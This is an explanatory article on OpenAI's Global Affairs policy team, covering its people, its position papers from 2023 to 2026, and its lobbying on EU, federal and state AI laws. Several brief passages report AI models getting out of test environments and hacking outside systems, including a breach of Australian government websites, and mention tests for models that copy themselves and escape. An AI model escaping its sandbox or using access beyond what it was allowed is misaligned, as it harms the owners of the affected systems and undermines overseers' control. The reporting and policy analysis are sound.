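# OpenAI Global Affairs: the company's policy blog and how its advocacy has changed since 2023

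## What OpenAI Global Affairs is and who runs it

OpenAI Global Affairs is the public policy team of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT. The team publishes under the same name on the company's website, where Global Affairs is one of ten newsroom categories. It also writes a Substack newsletter called The Prompt. Chris Lehane, who worked in the Clinton White House and later led policy at Airbnb, runs the team as chief global affairs officer.

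Besides publishing the blog, OpenAI advocates through direct lobbying, partnerships with governments and labor unions, memberships in outside organizations, and political committees, according to its page *Our approach to public policy*.

### What appears under the label

Lehane signs some of the pieces himself, including *How to Win as an AI Populist*, a special edition of The Prompt that offered candidates in the 2026 midterm elections an agenda for talking to voters about AI. Jones (2026), in *OpenAI lays out policy roadmap for US midterm elections*, dates the essay to Monday, January 19, and judges it more detailed and bolder than what many other AI companies will say in public.

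"Blueprint" is OpenAI's word for a longer set of proposals. The Economic Blueprint of January 2025 is an early one, and by June 2026 the team had written another on strengthening the federal body that tests AI models. Submissions to governments are drier. On June 12, 2023, OpenAI sent its *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023) to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, which was collecting comments on how to hold AI developers accountable. Most of it describes the company's own safety practices, and the measures OpenAI would accept from government come near the end.

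The label also covers partnerships with countries and reports on malicious use. The evidence for the partnerships is thin: by May 2026, an aggregator page titled *Global affairs* had listed a multi-year deal called OpenAI for Singapore. The evidence for the malicious-use reports is clearer. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), which OpenAI published on August 25, covers ChatGPT accounts that the company had banned.

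A post's date may not apply to all of its text. OpenAI published *A Primer on the EU AI Act* (2024), an explainer on the European Union's AI law, on July 30, 2024. It added a note that September about joining a voluntary pact, and in July 2025 it put a much longer statement at the top announcing that it would sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The page still carries the 2024 date, but its first several paragraphs are not evidence of what OpenAI thought in mid-2024.

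The team's newsletter, The Prompt, is chattier. OpenAI's *Open Weights and Open Gates* (2025), the August 5 issue, offered readers a weekly US edition and a monthly European one. The newsletter directory Reletter's *The Prompt* counted 58 issues by June 2026 and quotes the team's description of itself as "DC people @OpenAI". For most of that time, the newsletter mixed company news with policy argument but did not endorse particular bills. Around May 2026, in OpenAI's *Intelligence as a Utility*, the team said it was using the newsletter to endorse legislation for the first time, including the Kids Online Safety Act, a bipartisan Senate bill. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* added a video in which Lehane and colleagues discuss the week's news.

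### When the label came into use

OpenAI probably began using the label in October 2023. That July, the company was still publishing policy announcements on its general blog, including the voluntary safety commitments it made alongside other AI labs. On October 26, a few days before the UK government's AI Safety Summit, OpenAI (2023) published an update on its handling of the most serious risks. The update had an address in a separate "global-affairs" folder of the website by December 5 at the latest. OpenAI (2024) linked to that address in written evidence to a House of Lords committee dated that day, and linked to the July announcements at their old blog addresses.

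The NTIA comment complicates this a little, since it sat in the same folder and has a June 2023 date. But that date, June 12, is when OpenAI submitted the comment, and the company may well have posted it on the site later. The changeover was also inconsistent, since another October 2023 piece, OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness*, went up on the old blog.

OpenAI no longer puts new posts in the folder. They go in one general part of the site, and "Global Affairs" is now a tag that readers can filter by in the newsroom. A post can have more than one tag.

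### From Makanju to Lehane

Before Lehane, Anna Makanju led the work as vice president of global affairs. According to Aspen Security Forum's undated profile *Anna Makanju*, she spent eight years in the Obama administration, where her posts included senior policy adviser to the vice president and director on the National Security Council. She also worked on technology regulation at Facebook and SpaceX.

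Lehane's first title at OpenAI was vice president of global policy. Reuters' *OpenAI names political veteran Lehane as head of global policy, NYT reports* (2024) relayed an August 30, 2024 New York Times story about the appointment and described him as a member of the executive team. By March 2025, when Axios interviewed him for *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era*, he was chief global affairs officer. According to Aspen Security Forum's *Chris Lehane*, he previously held several jobs in the Clinton administration, co-founded a consultancy, and led policy and communications at Airbnb from 2015 to 2021. He then joined the investment firm Haun Ventures. He also sits on the board of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase.

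He openly draws on the Clinton years when discussing AI policy. In an early 2025 interview, Brunswick Review's *A Race for the World*, he recalled being in the White House in 1996, when officials first wanted to regulate the web like television and radio. By his account, those laws did not fit, so both parties focused on making sure Americans would build the new industry, and Congress passed the Telecommunications Act. He says that choice is why most major digital companies are American. He wants the same attitude toward AI, which he compares to electricity. He told Axios that state AI laws are based on the mistaken assumption that AI is like social media.

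This is in some tension with Lehane's argument for child-safety law. He cites social media as the mistake not to repeat, but social media grew up under the light rules of 1996. The two lessons are compatible if the 1996 approach was right for industry and wrong for children, but they support different decisions when a state legislature is considering a bill.

Lehane probably learned state and local politics at Airbnb, whose hardest political fights were with cities and states over short-term rentals and had little to do with Congress. OpenAI's later state-by-state approach resembles that work, though this is an inference from his résumé. His background as a campaign operative shows more clearly in a November 2026 memo on AI in the 2028 presidential race, which *OpenAI’s policy chief sets five AI tests for 2028* (Stanciuc, 2026) covered. Lehane likened support for a moratorium on data centers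 to the 2002 vote for the Iraq war. The comparison is about how a candidate's own party will later see a vote, and it doesn't depend on any technical claim about AI.

### The team in 2026

The team grew quickly in 2026, and Lehane's job widened and then narrowed. On January 13, the law firm Jenner & Block announced in *Ann O'Leary, Senior Government and Public Policy Litigation Leader, Joins OpenAI* (2026) that O'Leary had become vice president of global policy, the title Lehane had started with. OpenAI's chief communications officer, Hannah Wong, left the same month, and Lehane temporarily ran her team until late in the year.

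Around April, OpenAI put Sanghyun Lee in charge of policy for the Asia-Pacific region, including Australia, Japan, Korea, India and Southeast Asia. He was based in Singapore. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s Singapore-based APAC policy head leaving job after 6 months, source says* (2026) reported on October 9 that he was leaving. OpenAI had just apologized for its models' breach of Australian government websites. The report relies on a single unnamed source and does not establish that the two events were connected.

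The hires that tell most about strategy came in September. Curi (2026), in *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds*, reported three of them, all for work on state policy:

| Hire | Job at OpenAI | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Jessica Schumer | Policy and partnerships in the Northeast | Chief of staff at Obama's Council of Economic Advisers; Amazon's public policy work in New York; daughter of Senate Minority Leader Chuck Schumer |
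| Caulder Harvill-Childs | State policy and partnerships in the Southeast | Public policy at Meta; worked for Georgia's Republican House speaker, Jon Burns |
| Thomas MacLellan | State cyber defense policy | More than twenty years in cybersecurity and public policy, including at Palo Alto Networks and the National Governors Association |

OpenAI has a Democrat with family in the Senate leadership covering the Northeast and a Georgia Republican covering the Southeast, which suggests it expects to be active in statehouses for years.

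On November 2 OpenAI announced that Dan Driscoll, a former secretary of the Army, would become senior counselor for national security modernization, a new post focused on US allies. The company tagged the announcement "Global Affairs", but described him as working with senior leadership generally. A day later it hired Uber's president, Jill Hazelbaker, as chief corporate affairs officer, covering communications, reputation, brand, social media and partnerships. She had turned OpenAI down in the spring, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI hires Uber President Jill Hazelbaker to lead communications*. She was due to start in early December, reporting to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Constantin (2026), in *‘Most profound shift of our lifetime’*, describes Lehane as still leading global affairs, so he keeps policy while communications passes to Hazelbaker, who does not report to him.

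### Who makes the rules, and for which models

Much of what the team writes is about which government should regulate AI. In the United States, Congress can regulate commerce that crosses state lines, which includes nearly everything an AI company sells. Each state can also regulate what happens within its borders. State law applies where Congress has not acted, but federal law overrides it where the two conflict. Congress can even bar states from regulating a subject, or from requiring more than federal law does. Preemption is when a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. It spares companies from following many different rules. Whether it leaves the public better or worse protected depends on how strict the federal law is, since a weak one can override stronger state laws.

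In the Brunswick interview, Lehane described a division of labor in which Washington would handle the safety of the most advanced systems and states would handle matters closer to daily life, such as protecting children and curbing deepfakes. OpenAI later used the term "reverse federalism" for an approach in which large, powerful states adopt similar AI rules that together work as a national standard, even without a federal law. Curi calls it a way around Congress's inability to pass technology laws.

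"Frontier models" are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and only a handful of companies make them. Which models qualify changes as the technology improves, and definitions differ in ways that matter for law. The UK government's 2023 definition, which appears in Norton Rose Fulbright's *Informative preparatory papers on state of frontier AI and potential safety risks* (2023), covered models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. OpenAI's definition that October covered only models that would exceed them, so a rule based on it would have excluded every model already on the market. The EU's AI Act instead uses a fixed threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. A fixed threshold is easier to apply but becomes outdated as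 training methods become more efficient.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025, tests frontier models for the US Commerce Department. It began as a testing and standards body that worked with companies by agreement and had no power to stop a release. Proposals to strengthen it matter because they affect whether federal tests are advisory or a condition of release.

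Export controls are US rules limiting which countries and companies may buy advanced AI chips and related technology. A seller may need a license from the Commerce Department to ship a controlled chip abroad. OpenAI buys computing power that runs on these chips and wants to sell its services abroad, so it has an interest in where the chips may go and whether similar limits should apply to AI models.

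### What the evidence can show

On June 1, 2026, the Global Affairs team said that OpenAI neither directs nor has visibility into Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates). The Revolving Door Project, a critic of Lehane, contrasted this with press reports that he joined early conversations about shaping industry-friendly policy, and with donations from Brockman and his wife. Both accounts could be accurate, since executives can help start and fund a committee that their company does not run.

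A position paper is good evidence of what OpenAI was willing to ask for in public on a certain date, but it reveals little about how hard the company pushed or what its lobbyists asked for in private. Lobbying and campaign filings give names and dollar amounts, though US lobbying reports list the bills a company worked on without giving the side it took. Contracts and deals bind OpenAI to do something, so they are a bigger commitment than a blog post. But the text of a contract doesn't show whether the company signed it out of conviction or because it needed the revenue.

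## What the position papers ask for

In 2023 OpenAI asked for an agency that could license the most powerful AI models and revoke those licenses. By early 2025 it was offering voluntary cooperation in return for relief from state law. In 2026 it moved back toward binding rules and proposed compulsory federal tests, though the tests could not stop a release.

Six texts contain most of this history. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, given to a subcommittee on May 16, 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2023), asked for "licensing or registration requirements" above a capability threshold. Six days later, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) proposed an international authority. OpenAI published *AI in America* (2025), the Economic Blueprint, a week before Donald Trump returned to the presidency. In March 2025, Lehane (2025) sent the White House science office OpenAI's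 proposals for the new administration's AI Action Plan. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the federal blueprint of June 2, laid out a testing system, and Lehane (2026) added to it on September 9 in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*.

| Text | Who regulates? | Is it mandatory? | Can government block a release? | What happens to state law? | What international body? |
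|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, Senate testimony, May 2023 | A new federal agency | Yes, above a capability threshold | Yes, by refusing or revoking a license | Nothing in the written statement | Global licensing rules, perhaps with intergovernmental oversight |
| OpenAI, superintelligence post, May 2023 | An international authority | Yes, above a threshold | The authority could restrict deployment | Nothing | One like the nuclear energy agency |
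| OpenAI, Economic Blueprint, January 2025 | Federal agencies, working with companies | No | No such power requested | Companies that take part escape state rules on the same risks | A US-led coalition on safety standards |
| Lehane, Action Plan submission, March 2025 | A Commerce Department body | No | No such power requested | Companies that take part escape state rules on frontier model security | A compact among allies, mainly on infrastructure |
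| OpenAI, federal blueprint, June 2026 | CAISI, with certified outside assessors | Yes, once CAISI has the capacity | No | Federal law overrides state laws on the same frontier risks | The existing network of AI safety institutes |
| Lehane, policy window post, September 2026 | Congress, with states acting until it does | Yes | No such power requested, but governments would set standards for slowing or stopping development | States keep legislating for now | Compatible standards, with no body named |

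### Licensing in 2023

Under licensing, a developer needs a government's permission to build or release a model above some level of capability, and the government can refuse or withdraw that permission. Registration is weaker, since a company may only have to tell the government what it is doing. Altman asked the government in writing to consider some combination of the two.

Altman was bolder in person. Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana asked each witness for two or three rules they would make if they were king or queen for a day. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing, Altman first proposed a new agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", with the power to revoke licenses. He also wanted audits by independent experts and tests that a model must pass before deployment, such as whether it can copy itself and escape onto the internet. Senator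 Lindsey Graham compared this to nuclear power plants, which nobody can build without a license, and said a company has a reason to behave well if an agency can put it out of business. Altman agreed. Not everyone in the industry wanted this at the time. Christina Montgomery of IBM told Graham she didn't think a new agency was needed and preferred rules for particular uses of AI.

The proposal would have put little burden on OpenAI in 2023, however. Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted licensing as AI moved closer to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most mental work, and not for what models could do that year. In the superintelligence post, Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the risks of existing systems were comparable to those of other internet technologies. They opposed "burdensome mechanisms like licenses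 or audits" for models below a significant threshold, but did not say where the threshold was. The later papers are better evidence of what OpenAI will accept, because they concern models it was already selling or about to sell.

### The bargain of early 2025

The Economic Blueprint replaced OpenAI's earlier licensing proposal with a voluntary exchange. Companies that develop large language models could work with the government's national security agencies to design evaluations and test models. In return, they would get preemption of state rules on the types of risk those agencies handle.

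OpenAI argued for voluntary safety testing by citing the history of cars. Britain's Red Flag Act of 1865 required someone to walk ahead of every car and limited cars to four miles an hour, which OpenAI blames for stunting the British industry. American officials, meanwhile, built roads and eventually a national highway system. This history supports building infrastructure and avoiding unreasonable rules, but it is a poor argument for voluntary testing because the United States has had binding federal safety standards for cars since the late 1960s.

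Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, saw the blueprint as a pivot after the 2024 election. Two years earlier, OpenAI had stressed the importance of government oversight, and in ARI's view it was now rejecting that oversight in language borrowed from the political right. ARI slightly overstates the change, since OpenAI did want government experts to test frontier models. But OpenAI wanted the tests to be voluntary for companies, so ARI is right about the most important change.

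In the more detailed March submission, Lehane proposed a single "front door" to the federal government, run by the Commerce Department, "perhaps by reimagining the US AI Safety Institute". Companies would take part on a "purely voluntary and optional basis". The government would learn about risks and new capabilities early, and could test models on secure federal premises. Companies would receive classified threat intelligence, easier access to government contracts, protection for the information they shared, and protection from some liability, including preemption of state rules on frontier model security.

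Lehane gave two main reasons for preemption. The first was that state legislators had introduced 781 AI bills that year, and complying with many different laws would slow companies down. The second was that states can enforce their laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones, which gives Chinese developers an advantage. The second reason is an equally strong argument against strict federal rules, so the case for moving regulation to Washington depends on the first.

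The 781 bills covered AI of all kinds, but the preemption request was much narrower. Its example was SB 1047, a California bill on frontier model safety that the governor vetoed in 2024. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* predicted that the scope of preemption would be as contentious as preemption itself. Congress would have to define "AI", then decide whether to override state laws on developing models, on the products that companies build with them, or on how people use those products.

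OpenAI admitted in a footnote that preemption "will require an act of Congress". The White House office that received the submission could help with contracts and intelligence, but it could not give companies protection from state law, the main benefit they would get for cooperating. Lehane also set no consequence for a company whose model did badly in a test, so the company could presumably keep that protection just by taking part.

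The submission also covered copyright and energy. Under the heading "freedom to learn", Lehane argued that training AI on copyrighted works is fair use, the American doctrine that allows some uses without the owner's permission. He asked the government to defend that view in court and to stop other countries from imposing stricter rules on American companies, but did not ask for a new copyright statute. On energy, he wanted a law to speed up construction of power lines and gas pipelines, and special zones with faster permits and exemptions from environmental review. In an October letter, OpenAI (2025) called electricity "a strategic asset". By June 2026, OpenAI (2026) was also promising in its public policy agenda to pay its own way on energy, and it supported special electricity rates that make data centers cover the costs they create.

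Altman testified before the Senate on May 8, 2025, his first appearance before Congress in two years. Fortune (2025) reported that he warned a largely friendly committee against badly considered rules that would slow American AI.

### The federal blueprint of June 2026

A year later OpenAI viewed state laws more favorably. It now wanted Congress to adopt the matching safety laws that states had developed, an approach called "reverse federalism". OpenAI cited frontier safety measures in California, New York and Illinois as proof of a consensus. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) listed the elements he wanted other states to copy: a safety framework with public risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits.

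The approach gives states more freedom to pass similar laws than to pass different ones. Lehane warned of "policy creep" and did not want states to manage major national security risks or carry out highly technical reviews. On this view, a state that wrote much stricter rules than California's would add to the patchwork.

The federal system in the blueprint would work like this:

1. Congress makes CAISI permanent and funds it. CAISI gets faster hiring and access to classified computers, and its director reports to the commerce secretary or another senior Cabinet-level official.
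2. Once CAISI has enough expertise and capacity, developers must submit the most capable models for evaluation before public release. CAISI assesses what a model can do, how well its safeguards work and how much risk remains.
3. CAISI recommends ways to reduce the risk, but cannot approve or block the release. The developer makes that decision and must publish the findings and its response to them.
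4. CAISI has a deadline set by law. If it misses the deadline because it lacks staff or hardware, for example, the developer can release the model without penalty.
5. Large developers hire an independent auditor every year to check that they are following the law and their own safety frameworks. Assessors certified by CAISI also make periodic technical reviews, which cover powerful models in use only inside the company.
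6. Developers give CAISI measurements of their progress toward recursive self-improvement, which means AI systems driving the development of successively more capable AI systems. Outside assessors check the measurements using CAISI's methods.
7. With the framework in place, Congress preempts state laws on the same frontier risks. States continue to make policy on matters such as youth protection, electricity and AI education.

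These duties are much heavier than those OpenAI proposed in March 2025. OpenAI also changed its position on liability. Lehane's submission proposed liability protection for companies that cooperated, while the blueprint opposes "blanket safe harbors from responsibility" for severe harms.

The timing is less clear. Compulsory evaluations begin only when CAISI is ready, and preemption begins when the federal framework is "in place". OpenAI does not explain whether the framework is in place once the law passes or only once CAISI is testing models. If passing the law is enough, states could lose their frontier safety laws well before the federal tests begin, although the audits and incident reports might already be required. OpenAI's short announcement, *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), mentions neither preemption nor the limit on CAISI's power.

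### Should CAISI be able to block a release?

The best arguments for a power to block releases come from the 2023 hearing. Graham's point about incentives still applies, since a company that can lose its right to sell has more reason to take a bad result seriously. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified beside Altman, wanted a review like the one American regulators require for new drugs. A developer would have to show outside scientists that a model's benefits outweighed its harms before getting a license, and an agency could recall the model later. Both men's objections closely fit OpenAI's 2026 blueprint, which would let a developer receive an alarming evaluation, publish it with an explanation and release the model anyway.

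The deadline makes the problem worse. If Congress underfunded CAISI, it would weaken the tests without repealing anything, because developers could release their models whenever the agency ran out of time. Leaving that decision to developers is also in tension with the blueprint's own principle that representative government, not private companies acting alone, should decide how society manages frontier risks, which surely includes deciding whether to release a risky model.

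OpenAI gives several reasons for its design, though none deals directly with a model that does badly. It wants CAISI to take on responsibilities as it gains staff and credibility. It wants to protect iterative deployment, which means releasing models in stages and learning from their use. It also prefers several sources of expertise to "a single institutional gatekeeper". In July, Lehane added that governments and operators of critical infrastructure need the best models quickly to stay ahead of attackers.

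CAISI's inexperience is a good reason to delay giving it the power to block model releases, but not to rule that out. Releasing quickly matters most in cybersecurity, where defenders can use a new model to fix flaws straight away. The case for speed is weaker when a model helps people make biological weapons, because defenses against those take much longer to build.

Under the blueprint, companies would face enforceable penalties for breaking their safety and reporting obligations, and federal agencies could not use frontier systems that had never had a recognized safety evaluation. A published bad result might also deter customers. Apart from that publicity, the blueprint would put much more pressure on companies that avoid evaluation than on companies that do badly in one.

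### What September added

In the September post, Lehane urged Congress to pass "mandatory, capability-based national AI safety regulation" before it adjourned, even if the bill was imperfect. He wanted the rules to cover only the few well-resourced labs building the most capable systems, which is consistent with the threshold OpenAI had proposed in 2023. He also asked for two duties that the June blueprint did not spell out. Developers would have to monitor their models for misalignment, meaning behavior that violates human intent or set boundaries. They would also have to promptly notify in writing any organization whose security a model bypassed during development or testing, if the model then accessed, altered or destroyed protected material.

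The post mixes OpenAI's own practices with its requests to government. Lehane wrote that the company had introduced "a mandatory alignment-evaluation gate before broader internal deployment" for its Astra model, but he did not ask Congress to require this of other labs. He also promised that OpenAI would slow or stop work on systems it could not make safe. Later in the post, he asked governments to "establish shared safety bars for when and how development should slow or stop".

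In June, OpenAI wanted CAISI to give policymakers information about the pace of AI development. In September, it also wanted governments to agree in advance on the conditions for slowing down, which is a much larger request. Lehane wrote that safety should take priority if a lab could not meet safety standards without slowing capability growth. He did not say what the standards should be or who could enforce them, so the request is still well short of the licensing agency Altman had described.

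The missing details matter because of OpenAI's own research plans. Lehane wrote that fully autonomous recursive self-improvement was not happening and that nobody should pursue it until it was safe. He also wrote that OpenAI aims to build automated AI researchers that work under human supervision. A shared standard would have to define how much supervision is enough, and OpenAI would have a strong interest in how that is defined.

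Lehane was also more open to state legislation. He endorsed four California bills, some of which OpenAI had previously declined to support, and attributed the change to a recent jump in AI capabilities. One bill would create a process for approving independent safety assessors. He still preferred that the federal government require such assessments, but thought California could start the work. He did not mention preemption, although he referred readers to the blueprint that asks for it.

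### From an international inspector to a US-led forum

In 2023, OpenAI proposed an international authority for AI modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. The authority would oversee any AI project above a certain level of capability or computing power, and could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. Tracking computing power and energy use would help make this workable. Companies could adopt some of the rules voluntarily at first, and individual countries could follow.

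Altman, Brockman and Sutskever also suggested a collective agreement, backed by the authority, to limit how fast frontier capabilities could grow each year. Altman had been less definite at the Senate hearing, where he told Graham that controls needed to have global effect but did not necessarily require a world organization.

OpenAI's 2025 papers no longer called for an inspector, and neither of their plans for international cooperation included inspections of American labs. The Economic Blueprint called for a US-led coalition to work toward shared safety standards, and for Washington to make sure that other countries respected American standards. The "Compact for AI" in the March submission was mostly a plan to help allies get capital and supplies for AI infrastructure, with some common security standards attached.

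Safety became more prominent again in 2026. In the June blueprint, OpenAI wanted democratic countries to write compatible rules, share information and coordinate their responses to serious incidents. It hoped the network of national AI safety institutes would eventually develop ways for governments to check that agreed safeguards were in use. The public policy agenda mentions "international governance bodies" only among ambitious ideas that policymakers should begin to consider. These bodies would help governments coordinate.

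That summer, the heads of leading AI labs discussed an international framework at a meeting of the G7 countries with Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and Korea. Altman afterward proposed "a US-led international forum" in a Financial Times article, as Lehane recounted in July. The forum would set standards, provide impartial analysis of capabilities and risks, and make AI available to the countries and companies that followed its rules.

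An inspector on the nuclear model would have had power over every advanced lab, including OpenAI. The forum's main leverage is access to AI, so it would work best on countries that want to buy the technology. It is less clear what the forum could do to an American company that already has it. Lehane's September post partly addresses this. He wanted international approaches to cover when development should slow or stop, but he did not say which institution would apply them.

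### The November essay on 2028

The day after the 2026 midterm elections, Lehane (2026) argued in *Special Edition* that AI would be the main issue of the 2028 presidential race. He compared the moment to 1932, when industrialization and economic crisis had left many Americans feeling powerless and Franklin Roosevelt offered them the New Deal. He urged candidates to find a "third path" between letting AI advance "without speed limits" and leaving it under the control of "a self-appointed elite".

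His first question for candidates was how they would keep AI safe and people in control. He cited polling in which 66% of voters supported continued AI development, including 53% who wanted stronger safeguards, while 24% favored a pause. Some of the essay's polling was his own, and he didn't say how these questions were worded, so the numbers are better evidence of the political case he wanted to make than of public opinion.

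Kate Brennan, who leads work on AI policy and corporate power at the AI Now Institute, a research organization, criticized the essay in comments to TechCrunch, which Сизов (2026) relayed in Ukrainian in *OpenAI вже намагається вплинути на вибори 2028 року в США*. She saw a notable shift from OpenAI's 2025 agenda of faster development, fewer regulatory barriers and more infrastructure. But she objected to the New Deal comparison, calling it ahistorical at best and harmful at worst. She said the New Deal used state power for the public's benefit, whereas a private company was promoting policies for its own gain.

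Her point about self-interest is fair, though OpenAI's June and September proposals would also place real burdens on the company. The historical comparison is harder to defend, because the Securities and Exchange Commission, a New Deal agency, can stop a company from selling new securities to the public if its disclosures are misleading, while OpenAI wants CAISI to have no power to stop a model's release.

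## What the record of lobbying and political money shows

Until 2026, OpenAI's lobbyists mostly tried to weaken binding AI safety laws, or to let the company satisfy one government's rules by complying with another's. In spring 2026, the company began to back state laws that require audits. The political money is harder to interpret because the largest known donations came from OpenAI's president and his wife, not from the company.

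### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, and has separate rules for general-purpose models. In 2022, while European lawmakers were still drafting it, OpenAI told officials that a general-purpose system such as GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself. TIME reported on the lobbying in June 2023, a month after Altman had asked the Senate for a licensing agency. Under OpenAI's position, as under Altman's licensing proposal, the models the company was already selling would have been exempt from the strictest rules. The final law does not treat general-purpose models as high-risk by default, but other large technology companies had also lobbied for this outcome.

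In July 2025 OpenAI said it would sign the EU's code of practice, which developers can voluntarily follow to show they comply with the AI Act. Bloomberg reported on December 4, 2026 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

### SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act

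California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. The state's attorney general could have sued over severe harm. OpenAI opposed the bill in August 2024, arguing that frontier safety was a job for the federal government. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy*, from May 2026, attributes the veto partly to OpenAI's lobbyists. Newsom said he vetoed the bill because it set strict standards by model size without enough regard for where people used the models, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). His spokesperson told Politico that no single stakeholder engineers his decisions on AI.

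SB 53, the California law that followed, is much lighter. Large developers must publish a safety framework, release information about new models and report serious incidents, but they can do this without revealing much. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) gives the example of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which complies with a bare framework that describes its practices in general terms.

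OpenAI wanted SB 53 to require even less of developers. On August 11, 2025, seven weeks before Newsom signed the bill, Lehane (2025) asked him in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* to count a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU code or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the code and had committed to testing with CAISI, so under this proposal it would presumably have met California's requirements without doing anything new. Lehane argued that these bodies could run tests "that a state simply cannot do", some of which need access to sensitive information. He also warned against an AI version of the California Environmental Quality Act, the state's environmental review law.

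By September 2026 Lehane was listing SB 53 among the laws that OpenAI "has supported". Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Politico that OpenAI had worked consistently to weaken the bill. The letter to Newsom fits Calvin's account better, although a company can seek changes to a bill and sincerely support the result.

In New York, the RAISE Act also became a law about transparency and incident reports. Calvin said OpenAI watered it down, largely by pressing Governor Kathy Hochul to match California's version. Lehane described a similar method to Politico, saying that governors were "incredibly important" and that Newsom and Hochul were especially sensitive to the risk of their states losing AI business because of an overly strict law. Bullock's finding that the two laws' transparency provisions are substantially identical also supports Calvin's account of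 the outcome.

Lehane modeled this approach on data privacy, where technology lobbyists won nearly identical laws in many states while Congress passed nothing. Privacy advocates widely considered those laws too favorable to the industry, particularly because they stopped people from suing over violations. Lehane said AI would be different because OpenAI was asking states for relatively strong rules. That description overstated the strength of the California and New York laws but was more accurate for Illinois.

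### The change in Illinois

OpenAI supported an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability. In the spring of 2026, it withdrew that support and endorsed SB 315, which has transparency and reporting rules like California's and New York's but also requires independent audits. The legislature passed SB 315 soon afterward.

Calvin was pleasantly surprised, because he would have predicted that OpenAI would push Illinois to copy the other two states and leave out the audits. He called OpenAI's earlier state lobbying "extremely reactive and haphazard" and thought its work in Illinois looked more like a deliberate reset. His view is good evidence of a real change because he is a critic who had fought the company over several bills.

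But the audits may be weak. Under SB 315 the AI company pays its own auditor, and the law requires little more than competence and "generally accepted auditing standards". Bullock expects auditors to compete to cause their clients the least trouble. He blames the state's lack of capacity more than the drafting, since the law gives no agency explicit power to write more detailed rules.

### Four California bills in September 2026

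On July 15, 2026, Lehane wrote that states should not conduct "highly technical reviews" that federal experts could handle better. Eight weeks later, he endorsed California's SB 813, which sets criteria for designating independent organizations to assess AI systems.

The two statements don't strictly contradict each other. Under SB 813, outside organizations do the technical work, and Lehane had already praised Illinois in July for requiring independent audits. But California officials still have to decide which organizations are competent to examine a frontier model. If states lack the expertise to review models, they will also find it difficult to choose and supervise the reviewers.

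Lehane attributed the change to federal inaction and a recent jump in AI capabilities, but did not say which of the four bills OpenAI had reconsidered. He still wanted federal policymakers to set consistent standards for assessors' qualifications and access to sensitive information. His explanation is plausible, but Congress had been just as inactive in July, so the jump in capabilities has to account for most of the change.

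The endorsements also came very late. All four bills had already passed the legislature, and Newsom signed two of them the same day:

| Bill | What it does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SB 813 | Sets criteria for designating independent AI verification organizations | Signed September 9 |
| AB 1405 | Creates a state registry of AI auditors by 2029 and bars unregistered people from doing audits required for compliance with state law | Signed September 9 |
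| SB 1119 | Requires age checks, risk assessments, audits and parental controls for companion chatbots that minors use | Probably signed in September |
| AB 1864 | Makes companies that sell synthetic genes, or machines that make them, follow federal screening standards | Signed September 30 |

*Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) confirms that Newsom signed the two auditing laws, and *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists AB 1864. It is less certain whether he signed SB 1119. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) describes child-safety laws that include limits on chatbot sessions, and SB 1119 addresses similar issues.

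OpenAI's support could not have affected the votes in the legislature, and it probably did little to persuade Newsom. It put the company at odds with much of the software industry. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both auditing bills on the grounds that they would add to regulatory fragmentation, according to Xinhua. Lehane had made a similar argument to Newsom a year earlier.

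### Federal bills

OpenAI has been more cautious about endorsing bills in Congress. It supports the Kids Online Safety Act, but that bill mainly puts new requirements on social media platforms. Its clearest comments on frontier safety have been about the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released in June 2026.

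Under the draft, frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish safety frameworks covering the risk of a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). CAISI would get $100 million a year and the power to license auditors. In exchange, the law would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years.

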